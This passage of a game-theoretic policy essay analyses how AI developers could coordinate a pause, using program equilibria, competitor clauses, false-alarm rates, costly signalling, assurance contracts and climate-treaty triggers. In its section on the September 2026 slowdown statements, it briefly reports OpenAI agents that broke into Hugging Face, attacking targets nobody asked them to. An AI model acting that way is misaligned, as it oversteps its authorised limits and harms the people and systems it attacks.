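One solution is for a company to pause first. If the payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 70, R = 60, P = 38.5 and S = 7) apply to each month, a company that pauses alone for a one-month trial loses 31.5. If its rival then joins and both stay paused for the remaining 11 months of the year, the company gains 21.5 a month, or 236.5 in total. The trial is worthwhile if the company thinks its rival is at least 13% likely to join and stay paused. The time limit makes going first less risky, because a company whose rival does not respond loses one month rather than the whole race. But if a single month could decide the race, even a short trial might be too risky.

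The other option is for labs to start together on an agreed date, which a shared standard could set. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a starting point for safety standards shared by all labs. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

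### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for two players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Each player writes a computer program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's code before it decides. Suppose that both companies submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, pause. Otherwise, race.*

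The two programs match, so both companies pause and get 60. If one company submits a different program, the other company races, and the one that deviated gets at most 38.5. Neither company gains by changing its program, so Tennenholtz called the result a program equilibrium.

Basing each program's condition on the other program's text avoids the problem of two solutions. That text already exists, whereas the other company hasn't acted yet, so neither side has to wait for the other. Racing would also break the rule, because two identical copies of this program can only pause.

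This approach works only if the texts are identical, so an extra space in one of them would make both companies race. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program, which pauses unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Without the chance of an unconditional pause, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With the payoffs above, that chance could be as high as 68% before a rival would do better by always racing.

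Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010) extended the idea from programs to commitments in general. They wanted to avoid promises that make no sense together, such as those of two shops that each guarantee a lower price than the other. In their model, each player chooses from a menu designed so that every pair of commitments leads to a definite outcome, and may also choose not to commit. Under their commitment folk theorem, two players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee for itself.

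In the example, a company can guarantee itself 38.5 by racing. A mutual pause is therefore possible, but so are less equal arrangements. One company could race a quarter of the time while the other stayed paused, which would give them 62.5 and 46.75 respectively. Both companies racing is still an equilibrium. The theorem proves that conditional promises can support a pause, but not that companies will choose one or that its terms will be fair.

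Both results assume that each side can read the other's commitment, and that nobody can change a commitment or act against it after making it. Companies meet the first requirement by publishing their clauses. But a company's policy, unlike Tennenholtz's program, needs people to carry it out. Anthropic can also rewrite its policy, and has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so a rival that had paused because of the old version might get no warning. The companies' clauses also don't depend on each other's texts, whereas Tennenholtz's programs do.

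A joint contract would come much closer to the theory. Every company would sign the same text, it would take effect for all of them on the same day, and a court or an agreed penalty would make it expensive to break.

### When a clause makes it safer to start

A company in an assurance game may refuse to pause only because it fears that its rival will keep racing. In an earlier example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = −7), a company would pause only if it thought its rival was at least 90% likely to pause too. That example assumed that a company could not reverse a pause.

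Suppose the company's policy lets it resume once it learns that its rival is racing, and that this takes a tenth of the period covered by the payoffs. Pausing against a racer is then worth 1.1 instead of −7, because the company gets −7 for a tenth of the time and 2 for the rest. The required probability falls from 90% to 47%. If the rival has the same clause, it falls to 32%, because the company gains less by racing against a paused rival that would soon race too.

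A clause that lets a company stop pausing if its rival races can therefore persuade it to pause in the first place. The clause also reassures the rival, because a company that can protect itself is more likely to join. The effect depends on how quickly each company notices that the other is racing. If that took half the period, the required probability would be 75%. The calculation also assumes that the damage from pausing alone is proportional to the time spent doing it, which would be wrong if a short lead could settle the race.

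The trigger must also be something that both companies can check. Under a clause such as "If your lab starts a training run above an agreed size, we may resume", a rival that wants the pause to last knows exactly what to avoid. A rival can't tell what to avoid under Anthropic's lead clause, because it doesn't know how large a lead Anthropic considers significant or how close to a highly capable model counts as "soon".

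### When a clause lets everybody race

A vague trigger is most dangerous when the company that gains from invoking it also decides whether the conditions are met. Anthropic and OpenAI both make that decision for their own clauses. OpenAI must announce a change and share evidence, which gives outsiders a chance to object, but nobody can overrule its decision.

The words "meaningfully increase" also allow small increases in risk to add up. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and five other companies then loosen their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each could argue that its own contribution was not meaningful, yet together they would raise the risk by half, to 15%. The requirement to stay stricter than the careless rival would not prevent this, because all five could loosen their safeguards to just above the rival's standard.

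The two clauses support each other if only OpenAI and Anthropic have highly capable models and OpenAI can show that its own are safe. Anthropic must then delay until it matches OpenAI's precautions, and once it does, OpenAI has no careless rival to excuse it from its own promise. But a single outsider can release several companies from their promises at once.

Suppose a third developer releases a similar model with no safeguards. Anthropic's matching clause no longer applies, because it holds only if every competitor with such a model has a strong argument for safety. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if it meets its other conditions. Neither company has broken a promise, but the least careful or most optimistic developer has set the standard for all three.

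A matching clause that every competitor must satisfy is more likely to fail as the number of competitors grows. If Anthropic had five rivals with highly capable models, and each was independently 80% likely to satisfy the clause, the chance that all five would do so would be only 33%. A clause that required only most rivals to match would be harder for one rival to undo, but it would leave the companies that kept to it more exposed to the one that did not.

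Although these clauses can serve as excuses, a company that expects a reckless competitor may refuse to make any promise without an exit, and a promise with an exit still restrains it in other circumstances. A narrower exit would do less harm. For example, it could let a company match one dangerous capability of an outsider's model but require it to keep every other safeguard. OpenAI's clause is narrow in this way, allowing the company to adjust safeguards only in the capability area where the rival has been careless.

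### False alarms

Companies may also release themselves by mistake. Suppose that two companies have paused, that each checks every month whether the other is still paused, and that each wrongly concludes 5% of the time that it is not. If either does so, both race and the pause is over. The pause survives a month if neither company makes a mistake, which has a probability of 0.95², or 90.25%. It survives a year with probability

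0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%.

On average, it lasts about ten months, although neither company ever cheats.

| Chance that a company raises a false alarm in a month | Chance that a pause between two companies lasts a year | Chance that a pause among five companies lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 79% | 55% |
| 5% | 29% | 5% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.2% |

The table assumes that companies make mistakes independently and that each of the five can end the pause for everybody. If the same rumour always fooled both companies in the same month, a two-company pause with a 5% error rate would have a 54% chance of lasting a year.

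Requiring stronger evidence of cheating reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real cheating. Suppose each company gets one monthly estimate of its rival's activity, perhaps from the electricity use of its data centres. The estimate's random error has a standard deviation of 1, and secret racing raises the estimate by 2 on average. A cutoff of 1.64 above the normal level gives a false alarm in 5% of months without cheating and detects a cheat in 1.6 months on average. For a two-company pause to have a 90% chance of lasting a year without a false alarm, the cutoff must rise to 2.62, which increases the average detection time to 3.7 months.

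Waiting for a second alarm is somewhat more efficient than using a stricter cutoff. If a company responds only after two alarms in a row at the original cutoff, the pause lasts a year 95% of the time, and detecting a cheat takes four months on average. If the company instead responds to a single monthly estimate, with a cutoff strict enough to make the pause equally durable, detection takes about five months.

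### Forgiving rules

The grim trigger ends the pause forever after one alarm. A more forgiving rule requires a company that sees an alarm to announce it, after which both companies race for a fixed time and then return to pausing.

The next table uses the original cutoff, with its 5% false alarm rate, and the monthly prisoner's dilemma payoffs. The last column gives the smallest monthly discount factor at which a company does better by not cheating.

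| Response to an alarm | Share of months spent pausing in the long run | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 0% | 0.48 |
| Race for two months | 84% | 0.57 |
| Race for one month | 91% | 0.90 |

Racing for only one month as punishment keeps the companies paused most of the time, but it barely deters cheating. A company that cheats gains 10 immediately and often escapes detection, and the punishment is short if its rival does catch it. Deterrence therefore requires a monthly discount factor of at least 0.90. An ordinary business would easily meet this threshold, but a company that saw more than about a one-in-ten chance each month of somebody winning the race would fall below it and cheat. Two months of racing deters a much less patient company, but reduces the share of time spent paused by seven percentage points.

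These payoffs leave out another drawback of forgiveness. Companies keep whatever capability they gain during a month of racing, so each false alarm leaves them with more powerful systems. Each month of racing also brings some risk of disaster. As in Gan's model of two countries, the threat to race can be less credible when racing is very dangerous, even if the race would be short.

Another approach is to forgive at random. Under tit for tat, each player copies what the other did last time, so one mistake can start a long series of alternating reprisals. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous version that sometimes cooperates after a defection. With the payoffs used here, it could overlook about 68% of defections and still deter cheating, if the players are very patient and mistakes are rare. A company could not announce the months in which it would overlook a defection,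 because its rival would cheat in those months.

Companies could also investigate an alarm before they act on it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where each could privately question the other's compliance with their arms control agreements. A pause agreement could require a company that suspects a rival of cheating to send in an outside evaluator before its clause releases it from the pause. If inspections cleared up nine in ten false alarms, the error rate in the example would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of the pause lasting a year would rise from 29% to 89%. Inspections would have to be quick, because a company that was cheating could keep developing AI until the evaluator finished.

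## The slowdown statements of September 2026 as signals

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, leaders of four of the biggest American AI developers called for slower progress within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers must slow down. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. In an interview published the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

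Late that night David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to start slowing down before any law required it. Otherwise, he wrote, their statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests.

### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

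In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun helping to build its own successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had worked as a group against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

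Amodei wanted each company to give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, because it could not carry out the rest of the plan alone. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training, and that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones.

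On November 30, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with the evaluators had begun. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In the most discussed passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first major stage of building it) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before using a much more capable new model to develop later ones.

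Neither the delay nor the waiting period depends on what rivals do, so they are not conditional pause commitments. But rivals can learn more from actions like these than from an essay if the action requires a large enough sacrifice.

### Spence's condition

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree could raise a graduate's pay even if it taught nothing useful. If studying is harder for less able people, a long enough course is worthwhile only for the more able, and employers can use the degree to identify them. The degree would not work as a signal if studying were equally hard for everyone.

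The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants rivals to believe it would keep to a joint pause. A sincere developer would keep to one, and an insincere developer would race while the others paused. Suppose that being believed is worth 12 to either, and that each month of pausing alone costs the sincere developer 2 and the insincere one 4. A pause of m months separates them if

2m ≤ 12 ≤ 4m,

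which means that it must last between three and six months.

| Length of pause | Sincere developer's net gain | Insincere developer's net gain | Who would pause to be believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9 | 6 | Both |
| 3 months | 6 | 0 | Sincere only (the insincere one gains nothing) |
| 4 months | 4 | −4 | Sincere only |
| 6 months | 0 | −12 | Sincere, but only just |
| 8 months | −4 | −20 | Neither |

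A sincere developer would choose a pause of just over three months, because a longer one costs more and proves nothing further.

The example assumes that both developers gain equally from being believed. Aumann's objection to cheap talk suggests that an insincere developer may gain more, because it collects T when its rival pauses, while a sincere one collects only R. If being believed is worth 18 to the insincere developer, a pause must last at least four and a half months to deter it from imitating the sincere one. If being believed is worth 24, the insincere developer would pause for as long as the sincere one would, so no length of pause would distinguish them.

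A signal can make a rival more confident that a developer is sincere even if some insincere developers would also send it. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is 40% likely to be sincere. It also thinks that every sincere developer would pause for six weeks, but only 40% of insincere ones would. Seeing the pause should raise the rival's estimate to 63%. In the assurance game at the start, that would pass the 50% threshold for joining a pause, but not the 90% threshold for a company that thought falling behind would destroy it.

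Sacks proposed a harsher test: a company that refused to slow down alone would prove its bad faith. But a sincere developer could fail this test, because in an assurance game it also races if it expects its rivals to race. In "Cooperating against Catastrophe", a leader loses by slowing down unless the follower does too. The sincere developer in the table would turn down an eight-month pause.

### Endorsements, a share offering, evaluators and a delay

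Musk, Altman and Hassabis gave up almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown. The posts that Berkowitz quotes don't specify a speed or a date, and a developer that intended to race could have written any of them. The endorsements may still have helped a little, because each company now has more reason to expect the others to join a slowdown.

OpenAI passed up a chance to raise a great deal of money when it postponed its share offering. A developer planning to race would probably miss that money more than one planning to slow down, which is the kind of difference Spence's condition requires. But companies also postpone offerings because investors are nervous or because they prefer to keep their accounts private. OpenAI could also keep racing with private investors' money, so the postponement is weak evidence about its future speed.

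Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice and could reveal much more. Suppose any developer that admits them loses 1 in staff time and confidentiality, gains 12 from being believed, and loses 20 if it is caught breaking its commitments. An honest developer will let them in, but a cheating one will keep them out if they have more than a 55% chance of catching it. This works only if the developer has made a commitment that evaluators can check. Anthropic's evaluators can verify that it follows its own safety practices, but evaluators can't catch a company breaking a limit on development speed if it never set one.

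Anthropic's delay comes closest to a pause. At six weeks, it is too short to distinguish the sincere developer in the table from the insincere one, but it would be long enough if a month's delay lowered the insincere developer's payoff by 8 instead of 4. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a longer delay from the 14-day waiting period, which would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

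Lifland's figures measure how much later the danger arrives, but the strength of a signal depends on what the sender gives up. A company that releases a model six weeks late can lose sales even if the delay barely changes the longer race. But a company that secretly meant to race would care less about lost sales than about lost research, and it would lose only a few days of research.

Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case it gave up little by delaying. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Evaluators could check directly by comparing the company's plans from before the decision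 with what it did afterwards.

### Whether sincere developers pay less

The costs of 2 and 4 in the example could be net costs. Perhaps a month's delay costs each developer 5 in revenue and market position, but the sincere one values the safety work done in that month at 3 and the insincere one at 1. A pause then costs the sincere developer less, as Spence's condition requires.

Other differences between companies can hide this one. A sincere leader with more customers to lose might give up 7 a month, for a net loss of 4, the same as the insincere developer's. A company that is short of chips, or whose next model is not ready, loses little by pausing, whatever its motives. Secrecy can also remove the difference. If the insincere developer can secretly continue half of its capability work, its net loss might fall from 4 to 2, and a pause of any length would not distinguish it from a sincere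 developer.

Sincere worry about AI may even make a company more reluctant to pause alone. Another commenter on the same post imagines that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. A company that believes this about itself thinks that giving up its lead would endanger everyone, which a company that cares only about profit would not take into account.

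Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence weakens this reason for reluctance. He argues that Anthropic improves the rest of the industry by example, which he calls the Race to the Top, and he accepts that a company can still do this, though less powerfully, when it is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to race so hard. If a company in second place keeps much of its influence, a sincere developer gives up less by slowing down than Amodei's defenders suppose.

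### Whether the calls for regulation serve the companies

Sacks's suspicion has an economic basis. A large developer can afford auditors, lawyers and evaluators more easily than a small one, so strict rules may protect it from competition. A company that expects to profit from regulation could ask for it without sincerely fearing AI. Berkowitz suggests a more defensive motive. He argues that endorsing a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

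The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the companies did not invent the danger. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also notes that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said he hoped that competing organisations could be made to cooperate.

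This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. It is weaker evidence about any particular rule, since a frightened company can still prefer the rules that suit it. The details of what a company asks for reveal more. In November Amodei opposed letting federal law override most stronger state laws, and said that obeying new AI laws should not shield companies from lawsuits. Both positions expose Anthropic to costs that a company seeking only protection would want to avoid. They don't rule out regulatory capture, because lawsuits and extra state rules could hurt smaller rivals too.

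### Stopping alone or only together

In the autumn, the argument moved from whether the companies were sincere to what a sincere company should do. Alexander's post "Against SURA" attacked a position he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his description of it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop, and their employees resign, even if everyone else keeps racing.

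Alexander's first choice is a pause that all companies and governments join. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander gives his second choice, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe at the last moment. He compares stopping alone to giving up nuclear weapons while one's enemies keep theirs. Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that careful companies need a lead to be able to take precautions and that trailing companies would catch up during a pause.

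In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading lab stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if others do not follow. The lab defines the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everybody, and can tighten the definition later with other companies.

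The commenter's figures of 80% and 60% illustrate the effect of a time limit. Suppose a joint pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and a failed temporary pause would use up enough of the lead to lower that chance from 80% to 78%.

| What the company does | Chance of a good outcome if rivals join | Chance if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to pause if rivals do, and races meanwhile | 95% | 80% |
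| Pauses for a limited time, then resumes | 95% | 78% |
| Stops for good | 95% | 60% |

Stopping for good is better than racing only if rivals are more than 57% likely to follow, while a temporary pause requires only a 12% probability. Alexander's objection is therefore strong against a permanent stop but much weaker against Irving's proposal.

The offer looks better still, because the company loses nothing if rivals refuse. But it may be less likely to succeed. If an offer has a 10% chance of starting a joint pause, a temporary pause is the better choice when its chance of starting one is above 21%. Irving doubts that conditional pauses are simply easier to obtain. A company that agrees to pause unconditionally knows what it has to do. One that agrees to pause if others do must later act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies seldom do. The competitor clauses in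 the companies' safety policies support his view, since Anthropic admits it will often not know which of its own clauses applies.

Alexander's fallback has a different weakness. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that it amounts to the same plan as open nationalism about AI, in which the good side hurries so that the bad side doesn't get there first. Every developer that thinks itself the most careful can reason this way, and if they all do, they all race. The plan also relies on a lead that may not exist. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when the time comes. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but does not think this justifies asking one of them to give up.

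Mowshowitz thinks the camps differ less in practice than they appear to. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that the world should prepare for this. But he thinks moderate calls to stop probably help even if a pause fails, partly because people who quit and explain why make others take the danger seriously.

### Pausing first to persuade China

The AI Futures Project would go further than Irving. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by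 American companies alone cannot be enough.

Such a pause could meet Spence's condition. A government that only wanted to lull China would be reluctant to give up months of its lead, while one that feared AI would lose less by waiting. But China might read the pause as a result of accidents or domestic politics, and it might use the time to catch up. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts. A long pause also uses up the lead the United States would need if talks failed, which is Amodei's reason for limiting how far democracies slow down.

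### What evidence would decide the dispute

The main disagreement is over how likely rivals are to follow. The best evidence would come from a leading company that announced a pause of several months, let evaluators confirm it, and said in advance what response from rivals would extend it. Irving would have a strong case if rivals then paused too, and Alexander would have one if they sped up or hired away the idle researchers. Anthropic's delay is a poor test because it is short, covers only part of the company's work, and has no stated condition for rivals to meet. OpenAI's pauses in the autumn followed safety problems, so a slowdown there does not show that it was copying Anthropic.

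Measuring the gap between the companies before and after a pause would also help. A company loses little from a temporary pause only if it can keep most of its lead. In the example, if a pause that rivals didn't follow lowered the chance of a good outcome to 70% instead of 78%, rivals would have to be at least 40% likely to follow before pausing was better than racing. The value of Alexander's fallback depends on the same gap, since a company less than a month ahead would have almost no extra time to work on safety.

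The test of the companies' offers is whether they can agree on a written trigger and a date. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed terms that outsiders could check, Irving's doubts about conditional pauses would be much less persuasive. Another statement of concern from China would be weak evidence of its intentions, but permission to inspect its data centres would be strong evidence, because a government planning to race in secret would have a lot to lose by granting it.

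## Pledges that take effect only when enough developers join

Companies that want to pause together could sign a contract that binds none of them until a set number or share have signed. Economists call this an assurance contract, and the threshold is called the minimum-participation trigger. Unlike the competitor clauses in single-company policies, an assurance contract gives every developer the same text and starting date.

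Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike six feet high to stop a flood. A resident who works while the others stay at home loses 100. If everybody works, each gains 900, but a resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. People may refuse to help because they fear wasting their effort or hope to free-ride. If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people turn up, nobody risks wasted labour, but a resident can still gain more by staying at home while others build. If work will start only when everyone turns up, nobody can gain by staying at home, because the dike would not be built and the town would flood.

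The mayor's announcements change the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge that takes effect only when enough developers join protects a developer from S, the payoff for pausing while others race. If the pledge requires every developer to join, it also removes T, the payoff for racing while others pause.

### Five developers and three triggers

Suppose there are five developers. Each one that pauses gives up 2.5, and its pause gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. If k developers pause, each of them gets k − 2.5 and each developer that keeps racing gets k. A developer that pauses alone loses 1.5, although each would gain 2.5 if all five paused.

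| Trigger | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Four | 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| Five | 2.5 | No outsiders | 12.5 |

With a trigger of three, it is an equilibrium for exactly three developers to join. A member that withdrew would end the pledge and get 0 instead of 0.5, and an outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 3. Every developer would rather be one of the two outsiders, and the theory does not determine which three join. With a trigger of two, no developer would join, since the two members would lose 0.5 each.

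A trigger of five leaves no room for outsiders, but one refusal ends the pledge. A developer may refuse for reasons that these payoffs leave out, such as a hostile board or a belief that its models are safe. Suppose that each developer is independently willing to sign with the same probability, and that no more sign than the trigger requires. The average total gain for the five is then:

| Chance that each developer is willing | Trigger of three | Trigger of four | Trigger of five |
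|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 7.1 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 |

Requiring all five developers to join is best only if each is more than about 95% likely to be willing. Requiring four is best when that likelihood is between about 78% and 95%, and requiring three is best below that.

With any of these triggers, it is also an equilibrium for every developer to refuse. A developer that expects too few others to sign gains nothing by signing, and if signing costs even a little in legal fees, it will refuse. Tabarrok points out that such pessimism is self-fulfilling.

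### Whether the others would really give up

A trigger of five deters free-riding only if four willing developers would abandon the pause when the fifth refused. But those four could gain 1.5 each by writing a new pledge among themselves, and the fifth would then get 4 instead of 2.5. A developer that foresees this will refuse. A trigger of four fails for the same reason, because the remaining three could still gain 0.5 each. With a trigger of three, the threat to stop is credible, because if one member left, the other two would lose by continuing.

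The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, judged that when a treaty requires every country to join, the threat to do nothing without full participation would usually not be credible. It added that treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum they require, in which case one country's refusal would not stop them.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes a version with ten identical countries. Signatories choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each other country chooses the cuts that are best for itself. Without a treaty, each country gets a payoff of 3,800. With three signatories, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth country's payoff would fall from 6,200 to 5,600 if it joined,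 so membership stops at three. The treaty raises the world's total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

Three signatories therefore capture only 12% of the possible improvement. In the example with five developers, three signatories capture 60%, which suggests that pledges would achieve more in an industry with few leading companies. Other versions of Barrett's model allow large treaties, but when there are many countries, large treaties form only if cooperation would bring little benefit.

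*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows that countries hoping to free-ride may still choose a trigger that sustains a partial coalition. The five developers could have the same motive. Under a trigger of three, even the members get 0.5 instead of 0, so all five could support the rule while each hoped that others would pause.

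### Refunds and bonuses

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a collector who asks people to pay for a streetlight and refunds everyone if the total falls short. Suppose the light costs 100 and three people value it at 50 each. If two have offered 30 each, the third should offer exactly 40. Offering less would save a little money but lose a light worth 50. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, in such games, the group funds the light whenever it is worth its cost. The proof uses a demanding version of equilibrium in which players allow for small mistakes by others, which rules out the outcome where nobody offers anything.

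The result also assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, although a little uncertainty does not change it much. If the group can choose how many lights to have, one round of offers no longer guarantees the best choice, so Bagnoli and Lipman use a series of rounds instead. The length of a pause can vary too, so developers might do better to negotiate in stages, perhaps agreeing on one month before they discuss a second.

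In Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, if the contract fails, a sponsor pays everyone who signed a bonus on top of their refund. Suppose a pledge takes effect only if all five developers sign, and a foundation promises each signer 0.2 if the pledge fails. If the other four sign, a developer gets 2.5 by signing and 0 by refusing. Otherwise, it gets 0.2 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is now the best choice whatever a developer expects the others to do, so doubts about the others no longer make the pledge fail. If all five sign, the foundation pays nothing.

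The bonus does not persuade a developer that refuses on principle. The foundation would then owe the other four 0.8 in total and get no pause. A company that wanted to race might sign for the money if it was sure that another would refuse, so a signature would be weaker evidence of willingness to stop. When people value the good differently and keep their valuations private, success is no longer certain. In one of Tabarrok's examples, a profit-maximizing sponsor requires about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time.

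These theories fit donations better than a pause, because a collector can hold everyone's donations until the total is known, whereas developers have to keep pausing month after month. In a pledge among three developers, a member that secretly races gets a payoff of 2 instead of 0.5, and the other two fall to −0.5. A trigger doesn't prevent this, so the pledge also needs a penalty like the one that Han and colleagues proposed. In this example, the penalty must be more than 1.5, the gain from racing, and higher if some breaches go unnoticed.

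### The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols

Governments have set minimum participation requirements in two well-known environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, it would take effect on January 1, 1989, if by then at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after they met both conditions.

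The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. It could take effect only after 55 parties ratified it, including industrialized countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (United Nations, 1997). After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the treaty could not reach the 55% threshold without Russia, which had produced 17%, according to UN News' *UN’s Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005). Russia ratified the treaty in November 2004, and it took effect on February 16, 2005.

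Kyoto therefore took effect even though the largest emitter refused to join, as a trigger below 100% should allow. But *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) argues that making obligations depend on participation did little to change countries' behavior. Russia had promised only to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and in 2005 they were almost 29% lower. Russia's full 17% counted toward the trigger even though Russia did not have to cut anything. A pause pledge could have the same flaw if it counted a developer that is short of chips and would not have trained a new model anyway.

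Countries whose ratification the treaty still needed could also bargain. Canada and Japan insisted on generous accounting for carbon absorbed by forests and land before they would ratify. Canada joined on those terms, but its emissions in 2005 were still 30% above its target. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and the treaty continued without it.

Conditional offers had already failed before Kyoto. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax that would take effect only if the other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the plan. At Kyoto, European negotiators then offered to cut emissions by 15% if the other rich countries did the same, but settled for 8%.

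Montreal worked much better. Barrett attributes this partly to its ban on trading the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and to a fund that paid poorer countries' costs. The threat of the ban was enough, and members never had to use it. He also notes that ozone loss was an easier problem, because the damage was large, the substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. The two treaties show that governments can agree on a trigger and write it so that anyone can check whether it has been met. They do not show that a trigger makes a treaty effective, since both had one and only Montreal achieved much.

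### Agreements to pause after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an early proposal for AI companies, used a different kind of trigger. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and similar models. The other developers would then stop work on similar models too, and they would all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

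This scheme starts a pause when a model fails a test, however many developers have joined. The two kinds of trigger would work well together in a contract that binds nobody until enough developers have signed, and then requires a pause only after a failed test. Testing could also reduce the number of members the contract needs. If each pause after a failed test gave every developer 2 instead of 1, two members would gain 1.5 each, whereas an ordinary pause is worthwhile only with at least three.

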